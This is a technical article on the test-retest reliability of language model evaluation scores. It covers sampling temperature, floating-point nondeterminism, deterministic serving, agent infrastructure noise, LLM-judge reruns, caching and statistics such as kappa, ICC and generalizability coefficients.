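# Test-retest reliability of language model behavioral measures, from whole benchmarks to single items

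## What repeated measurement means for a language model

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measuring procedure gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory for tests taken by people. Reliability now also matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers, researchers and regulators judge them by their evaluation scores, and a second run of the same evaluation often gives a somewhat different score.

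Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had one language model compare two other models' answers to 500 prompts three times, with nothing changed between runs. The overall scores were close, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 on a scale from 0 to 100, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two runs, for instance from a win to a tie. Similar numbers of changes favored each model, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall score. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. A language model scored the same outputs five times, and the overall score moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 10% to 14% of the 9,045 individual outputs did not get the same score every time.

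A behavioral measure is any score that an evaluator computes from a model's outputs, such as accuracy, a refusal rate, a safety rating or a questionnaire score. An evaluation consists of items, each a single question, prompt or task. Items on one subject or category of risk may form a subscale with its own score, as the chemistry questions do in a science test. The aggregate score covers every item. A run is one complete pass through the evaluation, and a rerun repeats it with nothing deliberately changed.

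Two settings affect how much a model's output varies. Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each candidate token i the model computes a number z_i, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the chance of choosing it:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with z values of 2 and 1. The more likely token is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator used to draw tokens, so the same seed should give the same draws.

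Evaluators who want repeatable results often set the temperature to zero, but this does not guarantee repeatability. The scoring model in Yorke's experiment ran at temperature zero and changed its verdicts more often than the one in *ListQA*, which ran at 0.7, although the two models had different tasks. Some models also no longer allow the setting. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not accept a temperature value.

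### True score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of test scores, treats any observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over endlessly many independent administrations of the same test. The error is whatever separates one particular administration from that average. Errors defined this way average out to zero and do not correlate with true scores, so across a group of test-takers the variances add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

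reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and it depends on the group as much as on the test. If ten models have true scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluation's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, reliability is 25/26, or 0.96. If the ten models are close competitors whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same error gives a reliability of 0.5.

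The ratio can also be high when scores seldom repeat exactly. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT model graded 996 short answers three times each. The reliability of a single run, measured by an intraclass correlation, was 0.935, but average exact agreement between runs was 0.361. The runs differed by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, which was small compared with the differences between answers' scores.

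Reliability limits validity, the extent to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. The observed correlation between a measure and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion can reach only about 0.63. High reliability does not establish validity, however. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The two-degree error is part of T, so repeated readings cannot reveal it.

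### What counts as a repetition

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure. This description does not specify what may change between replications, and the established kinds of reliability differ in what they allow to change.

Test-retest reliability is the consistency of results when only the occasion of measurement changes. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems five times each, both through the API, which software uses to send requests to a model, and through the ordinary chat websites. Two runs gave the same right-or-wrong result on an item 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time on the websites.

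Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of results between versions of a test that should be equivalent but differ in wording or layout. In 2023, Coda-Forno and colleagues gave 12 language models alternate forms of an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled the answer options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that reliability was acceptable for six of the 12. Lin cites Oh and Demberg's finding that relabelling the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Rerunning the same prompts would not have revealed this, because the labels would have stayed the same.

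Internal consistency is how well answers to items meant to measure the same thing fit together, and it can be measured with a single administration. Sühr and colleagues found models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A model could give the same two answers on every run, so its test-retest reliability would be perfect even though the answers contradict each other.

When outputs need grading, agreement between raters also matters. The rater is now often an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Yorke tested three judges on the same pairs of answers and found that verdicts varied more between judges than between reruns of a single judge. Chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give, ranged from 0.435 to 0.549 between judges and was 0.763 between reruns.

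Whether each of these variations counts as error depends on the claim being made. The professional standards for testing, in AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), treat differences between qualified raters as error. They also treat differences between test forms as error if the tasks represent a wider domain of similar tasks. A reliability figure based only on reruns leaves out both kinds of error.

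### Retesting a person and retesting a model

If a psychologist retests a person too soon, the person remembers the earlier answers, and if the retest comes too late, the person may have changed. Taking the test can also change what it measures, as when an anxiety questionnaire makes someone more anxious.

A language model called through an API works only from the text in each request, with no memory of earlier calls. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, concludes that retesting a model shows how much its responses to the same input vary, whereas retesting a person shows how stable a trait is over time.

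This fresh start takes some care. Chat products may store a user's history and feed it into later conversations. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues switched off memory and chat history, began every trial in a new browser profile without cookies, and opened a new chat window for each question. Asking a whole questionnaire in one conversation also makes the answers less independent, because earlier answers become part of the input for later ones and push the model towards consistency with them. Software that stores responses and returns the stored copy when a question is repeated will produce perfect but meaningless agreement. Lin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had not built this into their services, but warns that researchers' own tools may do it.

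Language models are also easy to test repeatedly. Xu and Wu gave three OpenAI models 900 items 50 times each, collecting 135,000 answers, more repetition than any human subject would tolerate. With enough repetitions, an evaluator can approximate a model's true score, which is purely hypothetical for a person. If a model gets an item right half the time, 50 independent tries estimate that rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

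A thousand answers from one model are a thousand observations of a single subject. Lin lists as a common error analysing them as if they came from a thousand independent participants, which makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Rerunning one model gives an estimate of Var(E) in the formula above, but estimating Var(T) requires several models or, when testing a judge, several answers for it to grade.

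A hosted model can also change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token, and tracked the probabilities returned with it. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware running the old one, but any of these can alter the outputs.

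Two runs from different months may therefore differ because of error or because T has changed. Changes over the longer interval can be worth studying in their own right. *GardenBench* (2026) gives the same model the same prompt at the same time of day on different days, so its consistency figure covers drift as well as chance variation. To estimate chance variation alone, running everything close together on a fixed version is safer, as Yorke did by completing all of the main runs in one day.

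An aggregate score can hide much of the real change between announced versions of a model. Xu and Wu measured a gain of 2.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on a test of graduate-level knowledge. Counting only statistically significant shifts, the pass rate rose by at least 20 percentage points on 8.2% of the items and fell by at least that much on 5.0%. With one run per version, an evaluator could not have distinguished these items from ones whose results changed by chance.

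### Human yardsticks

Reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90 are common benchmarks for established psychological instruments. Lin cites the Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used personality questionnaire, which reaches 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks. *We need to talk about reliability* describes one recommendation of at least 0.7 for basic research and at least 0.9 where important decisions depend on the result. The second figure is stricter because even at 0.9 the standard error of a score is almost a third of the standard deviation between people. Test-retest studies have used looser rules, and under some of them anything above 0.75 is excellent. These thresholds are largely convention even for people, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* argues that no convincing general standard exists.

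The standards for interpreting human retest coefficients carry over badly to language models. Moods, events and forgetting help explain why people retested after eight weeks might show a coefficient of 0.8 rather than 1. None of these affects a model rerun on the same afternoon, so the same 0.8 would point to a good deal of noise in the procedure.

Reliability coefficients also depend on the group being measured, as Zhu (2026) showed with an internal-consistency coefficient in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers against ten-point checklists and made the wrong call on 4.72% of the points. The coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations that kept the error rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 when all the answers had the same underlying quality to 0.68 when they differed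 widely. Anyone applying a cut-off of 0.7 to Zhu's data would have rejected even a grader that made no errors.

### The same items or new ones

Asking whether a score would recur can mean asking whether it would recur on the same items or on new items of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Run noise is variation between runs on the same items, while item-sampling noise is the variation that would come from drawing a different set of equally suitable items.

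A model that always gets the same 80 of 100 items right and always fails the other 20 scores 80 on every rerun, so its score has no run noise. The score would still vary across sets of 100 items from the same source, with a standard error of 4 points, because the share of hard items would differ between sets. If a model instead has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, its score has the same standard error of 4 points between reruns on identical items. Averaging 50 runs reduces that error to about 0.6 points, but it doesn't help for the model with fixed answers, where only more items would reduce the error.

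Real evaluations fall in between. NIST reported two benchmarks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The first has word problems about small tables of data, and the second requires a model to say whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the penguin problems were more consistent within each question but differed more between questions. Reruns would therefore reduce the noise in the fallacies score more than in the penguin score, while extra questions would help the penguin score more.

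Which question to ask depends on how the result will be used. A company checking whether an update broke a fixed set of test cases needs to know only about those cases. A claim that one model is better than another at chemistry also covers chemistry questions that weren't in the test, so it requires the wider margin of error. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

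## Setting up reruns: what can change between identical runs

A rerun can give different results because the model samples different tokens, the server rounds its arithmetic differently, or the provider has replaced the model. In agent tests, the machine running the test can also affect the results. A judge may score the same answer differently the second time.

### Drawing tokens

Softmax is the formula that turns a model's z values, which engineers call logits, into probabilities at temperature τ. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 1, and 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at 0.5. To draw a token, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 into consecutive intervals as wide as these probabilities, generates a random number in that range and takes the token whose interval contains it. A random number of 0.70 gives the second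 token at a temperature of 1 and the first token at 0.5.

Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next one, and the small chance of drawing a different token at each step adds up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a 99% chance at every step, only 13% of 200-token answers will use the most likely token throughout. Answers with different wording may still reach the same conclusion.

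Dividing one token's probability by another's shows how temperature acts on the gap between them:

p_1 / p_2 = exp((z_1 − z_2) / τ)

If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. If the difference is 0.01, it is only 1.1 times as likely even at 0.1. At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the largest logit, however small the difference, instead of sampling at random. This is called greedy decoding.

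Lowering the temperature to make a score repeat also changes what the score measures. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question and a 40% chance of choosing one wrong answer. At a temperature of 0, it will choose the right answer on every run. Evaluators can end up with different temperatures without noticing. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 across four software libraries used to run GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question science test.

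### What a seed fixes

Using the same seed guarantees the same token only if the probabilities are also the same. In the three-token example at a temperature of 1, a random number of 0.6655 selects the second token. If a rounding difference raised the first token's probability from 66.5% to 66.6%, the same random number would select the first token instead.

The random numbers also have to reach the same requests in the same order. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) notes that this is hard to coordinate when many machines share the work. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that repeatability can fail even in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Seeded outputs repeated when every request on the server used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which a neighboring request used greedy decoding or top-p sampling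 (which draws only from the most likely tokens).

Some providers do not let users set a seed. Reusing a seed helps with debugging but hides the variation that a reliability study needs to measure. An evaluator who wants to estimate run noise should give each run a new seed and record it.

### Why temperature zero still varies

In an early demonstration, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on half of the college mathematics questions, but its full text was not identical across the ten runs on any of them. On a simpler task about following directions, its answer stayed the same on 99.6%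 of questions and its full text on 46%.

Atil and colleagues could only guess why results from models behind commercial APIs varied between identical runs. But Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding up a server. Later work traced the variation to the way servers do arithmetic.

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, its values are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds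 down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A model's logits depend on many such sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts that it computes side by side. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences between identical runs to batch size. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits the sums. Batch size changes with traffic, so a request's arithmetic depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The company rejects a common explanation, that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a language model seldom uses the kind of addition whose result depends on that order.

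The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is chosen, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, then 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore chose different words, and the rest of each answer continued from different text. Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, describes a test by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 answers to one prompt were identical for 102 tokens and then split 992 to 8 on the next.

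Xin and colleagues measured how much such differences affect a benchmark score. They ran a Qwen model on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. Changing only the load changed the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.71% and 94.01%. For a larger Llama model, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16, and accuracy again varied by only 0.3 points.

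### How much precision and hardware matter

Yuan and colleagues tested four models that are small by current standards (7 or 8 billion parameters) on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They ran each model on each benchmark in 12 hardware setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They did this in BF16, in FP16 (a 16-bit format that keeps slightly more digits than BF16) and in the 32-bit format FP32.

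The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. With greedy decoding in BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The standard deviation was 5.74 points in FP16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviations in BF16 were between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. The text of the answers changed much more than the scores. Over 90% of the DeepSeek model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere across the setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

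These figures combine changes of machine with changes of batch size, so someone rerunning a test on one machine should usually see less variation.

The evidence that limited precision causes variation is weaker for tests that sample tokens at random. Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 runs on AIME'24 and found a standard deviation of 1.7 points across setups for the same DeepSeek model in BF16. They attribute most of such variation to limited precision, but random sampling could produce nearly as much. If the model had an 85% chance of solving some problems and a 15% chance of solving the rest, the average over 480 answers (16 runs of 30 problems) would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, whereas limited precision should make the BF16 figure larger.

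For a single greedy run, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. They also built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and does the arithmetic in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

### Deterministic serving

Evaluators who run open models themselves can now turn on deterministic inference in vLLM and SGLang, the two serving programs these studies use most. Both modes fix the order of the arithmetic so that it doesn't depend on the batch. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the mode as off by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as an opt-in beta feature.

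The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34%, down from 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original code. Xin and colleagues measured larger slowdowns on bigger models under realistic traffic, with each token taking 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. With their own system, Detent, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowness may be why operators have largely confined deterministic inference to debugging and verification.

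The guarantee also has limits. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if the same prompt and sampling state always give exactly the same logits on a fixed model and setup. They tested two configurations each of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM configurations and one of SGLang's passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every kind of test, although usually fewer than in the ordinary mode. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so checking the list before relying on the mode is worthwhile. Changing the type of GPU can also change the results (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026).

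A repeatable score is not necessarily more accurate. At the two higher server loads, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.63% on GSM8K with the Qwen model, and Detent scored 94.16%. Each system produced the same text at both loads, but the two systems order their arithmetic differently. An evaluator with access to only one of them would see no variation between runs and have no sign that another equally good ordering gives a score about half a point away.

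### Changes behind an API

Users of a commercial API cannot control the arithmetic, and Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggests that the model or its software may change during any study lasting weeks. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version of the model where the provider offers one. If they are comparing two models, testing them in separate weeks is riskier than alternating between them, which exposes both to any drift in the testing setup.

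For open models, scores can depend on the provider even when the weights are the same. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. The requested reasoning effort did not reach Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary service OpenRouter, so a model performed the same at all three effort levels. If an intermediary switches providers between requests, these differences add to the run noise.

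### The machine an agent works on

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Its score can depend on the computer it works on as well as on the tokens it generates. Differences in the tokens alone can change the score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points on a software benchmark, even at temperature zero.

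Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* studied how the machine running the tests affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of processing power and memory. Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that container errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Its system treated the recommended memory as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

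Anthropic then ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Extra resources mostly prevented crashes, up to three times the recommended amount. The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

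The 6-point gap comes from changing the settings, so it overstates how much scores would vary in a careful rerun. It becomes a problem when two runs use different settings and nobody records them. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels are statistically indistinguishable. The right margin between the two levels depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising the memory fivefold added only 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because APIs respond more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this effect.

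The software inside a container can also change. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, some of the largest gains in pass rate were on tasks that had been failing because their software had changed. Version 4.0 set resources by Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely reach.

### Rerunning only the judge

When a language model does the grading, an evaluator can rerun a test by generating and grading new answers or by regrading the old ones. Yorke's experiment and the one in *ListQA* both regraded stored answers, so their figures leave out any variation in the answers.

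The two kinds of rerun can separate the sources of noise. Let σ_a² be the variance, on one item, between the scores that newly generated answers deserve from the judge on average, and σ_j² the variance between repeated judgments of the same answer. Regrading stored answers estimates σ_j². Generating and grading afresh each time estimates σ_a² + σ_j², so subtraction gives σ_a². With m answers and k independent judgments of each, the variance of the item's average score is:

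σ_a² / m + σ_j² / (m × k)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 points between answers and 0.3 between judgments of the same answer. Averaging ten judgments of one answer gives a standard error of 0.81 points, while averaging ten answers judged once each gives 0.27. Regrading takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how much the tested model varies.

Regrading stored results is the right choice when only the grading has changed. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate whether this is enough. A change in the first number means users must rerun the agents, a change in the second means they need only regrade, and a change in the third means they can keep their old scores. Some agent tests use a language model to play a customer. Changing that model affects the conversation itself, so regrading is not enough.

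### When a rerun is not a rerun

Caching can make a procedure look perfectly reliable. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had judges score each answer three times through a gateway, software that passes requests on to model providers. The gateway stored responses, and for 99.8% of the repeats it returned an exact copy of an earlier one instead of calling the judge again. The measured run noise was zero. The response identifiers revealed the copies, because Anand had logged them for every call, along with the model version, the time and a fingerprint of the prompt.

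Repeated response identifiers are better evidence of a cached response than identical text, because a judge that returns a single number will often give the same one again without a cache. Researchers can test for caching before the main study by sending an open-ended prompt several times at a high temperature. A long answer that comes back word for word is almost certainly a stored copy. Prompt caching is a different feature, in which the server reuses its computations on the input but still generates a new answer. It may introduce small rounding differences.

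Missing responses can also distort a rerun. Some of Anand's judges returned nothing because their token limit was high enough for a score but not for the reasoning before it. Epoch AI counted API errors as wrong answers, which suits its comparison of providers but would understate a model's ability. An evaluator should decide before the first run whether to retry errors or count them as failures, and use the same rule in every run.

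### Matching the rerun to the claim

What to hold fixed depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Others can reproduce this exact output | Weights, software, number format, GPUs, sampling settings and seed | Nothing, except server load if the software is batch-invariant |
| This model scores about this much in this setup | Model version, provider, prompts, temperature, machine limits and judge | Seeds and ordinary server load |
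| The judge grades consistently | Stored answers, judge version and grading prompt | The judge's token draws and server load |
| The score holds wherever the model runs | Weights, prompts, temperature and judge | Provider or hardware, as well as seeds |
| The service performs steadily over months | Prompts, requested settings and judge | Dates and any updates by the provider |

The second claim is the usual one for a benchmark score, and it requires several complete runs with new seeds. For coding tests that others will compare, Anthropic suggests spreading the runs over several times of day and several days. This averages out traffic effects but gives the provider more time to change the model. A study that aims to measure only run noise should therefore complete its runs within a short period and record when each one took place. The judge in the last row may also be a hosted model that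 changes. Regrading one fixed set of old answers each month would show whether the judge has drifted.

Evaluators should log enough to check afterwards what stayed the same between runs. Lin recommends recording the provider, model version, query date and sampling settings, and archiving the exact prompts, raw outputs and code. Based on Anand's experience, the log should also include response identifiers. Evaluators who host a model themselves should also record the serving software, number format, GPU type and count, and batch settings. For agents, the log should also include the container version, the guaranteed and maximum resources, the time limits and every infrastructure error.

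## Choosing a statistic for stability

The same runs can look stable by one statistic and unstable by another. Yorke's three overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, but 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between runs. Some statistics measure how far a score moves or how often an outcome changes, while reliability coefficients compare that variation with the differences between models.

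### How far a score moves and how often an outcome changes

The standard deviation across runs needs only one model and has the same units as the score. If x_r is the score on run r and x̄ is the average of k runs:

s = √[ Σ_r (x_r − x̄)² / (k − 1) ]

The standard deviation is hard to estimate precisely from a few runs. With three runs and roughly normal noise, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate, so Yorke's data are consistent with any true value from 0.3 to 3.8 points. With ten runs, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

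Exact agreement is the share of items with the same outcome in two runs, and the flip rate is the share with different outcomes. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs will give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Exact agreement suits categories better than fine-grained scores, because two runs rarely match exactly on a scale with 100 possible values.

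High agreement can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. Suppose a model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful prompts in each of two runs and complies with 30, but only 15 of those 30 are the same prompts both times. The outcome is the same on 97% of prompts. Two runs that each complied with 30 prompts at random would already agree on 94.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance:

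κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here kappa is only 0.48, but the same 3% flip rate would give a kappa of 0.94 if the model had refused half of the prompts in each run. The low value reflects a real weakness, because a prompt that got a harmful answer in one run had only a 50% chance of getting one in the other.

For ordered ratings, such as 1 to 5, plain kappa penalizes a change from 4 to 5 as much as a change from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger changes more. When the penalty is the squared distance between ratings, weighted kappa estimates the ICC, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes.

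### One table, several verdicts

The table below shows invented scores for two groups of four models. In both groups, the models' scores change by 6, 8, 4 and 6 points between runs.

| Unequal models | Run 1 | Run 2 | Close rivals | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 86 | E | 74 | 80 |
| B | 73 | 81 | F | 72 | 80 |
| C | 71 | 75 | G | 73 | 77 |
| D | 66 | 72 | H | 71 | 77 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores in two runs, x and y, follow a straight line:

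r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Pearson's r does not detect a change that affects all models alike. If every score rose by 20 points on the retest, or every gap between models halved, r would still be 1.

An ICC starts by splitting the variance into parts. With n models and k runs, an analysis of variance gives three mean squares. MS_models is k times the variance of the models' averages, and MS_runs is n times the variance of the runs' averages. MS_error is the sum of squares left after removing both kinds of average, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1). The variances due to models, runs and leftover error are then:

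σ_m² = (MS_models − MS_error) / k

σ_r² = (MS_runs − MS_error) / n

σ_e² = MS_error

For models A to D these come to 35, 17.7 and 1.3. For models E to H, the model variance is only 1 and the other two are unchanged. The two main forms of the ICC differ in whether a shift of the whole run counts as error:

ICC for consistency = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_e²)

ICC for absolute agreement = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_r² + σ_e²)

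Both describe the reliability of one run. For the average of k runs, σ_r² and σ_e² are each divided by k.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) converts a coefficient back into points. For absolute agreement, with s² as the sum of the three variances above:

SEM = s × √(1 − ICC)

| Statistic | Models A–D | Models E–H |
|---|---|---|
| Models with exactly the same score | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.45 |
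| ICC, consistency, one run | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one run | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two runs | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Models with the same verdict at a pass mark of 75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Kappa for those verdicts | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| SEM, absolute agreement | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |

The test is excellent for ranking models A to D, because their order stayed the same in both runs and the consistency ICC is 0.96. But if every model that scores at least 75 is certified, one model passes after the first run and three pass after the second. Among the close rivals, even the ranking is unreliable. The SEM is the same for both groups because it measures only the noise.

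The gap between consistency and absolute agreement can be just as wide in real data. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human experts who rated nine models' replies to people seeking mental health support. For empathy, GPT-4o's ratings and the experts' had a consistency ICC of 0.835 but an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.288. GPT-4o ranked the models in a similar order to the experts but scored them about 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale.

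Researchers disagree about which form of the ICC suits a retest. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* counts ten forms. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on the best one. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* recommends absolute agreement for every test-retest study. Many studies don't report which form they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients, found that none of the studies using an ICC named the form.

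For language models, computing both the consistency and absolute-agreement forms is a useful check. A model called afresh through an API can't improve with practice as people may, so a rerun under the same conditions should shift all scores together very little. If absolute agreement is much lower than consistency, as it is for models A to D, something probably changed between the runs, such as the judge or a token limit.

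### Variance components

Each cell of the small table is a model's total score. Scores for each item allow an evaluator to separate more sources of variation. The score of model m on item i in run r is then:

X_mir = μ + a_m + b_i + c_mi + e_mir

Here μ is the overall average, a_m is how much better or worse than average the model is, and b_i is how easy the item is. The interaction c_mi is how unusually well or badly this model does on this item, perhaps because it has memorized the answer. The last term, e_mir, is what changes from run to run. The variances of these four effects are the variance components σ_m², σ_i², σ_mi² and σ_e².

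A single run cannot separate σ_mi² from σ_e², because a lucky guess looks the same as a real strength on that item. Repeating the items separates them, which is why Anand had each judge score every answer three times.

Generalizability theory, which educational testers developed, uses the components to calculate the reliability of a score averaged over n_i items and n_r runs:

G = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mi² / n_i + σ_e² / (n_i × n_r))

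This generalizability coefficient describes how well an evaluation ranks models. It leaves out σ_i², because models that answer the same items benefit equally from easy ones. If the level of the score matters, adding σ_i² / n_i to the denominator gives the absolute coefficient, Φ (phi). *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives formulas for both coefficients. If whole runs can shift up or down, as in the small table, Φ also needs a run component.

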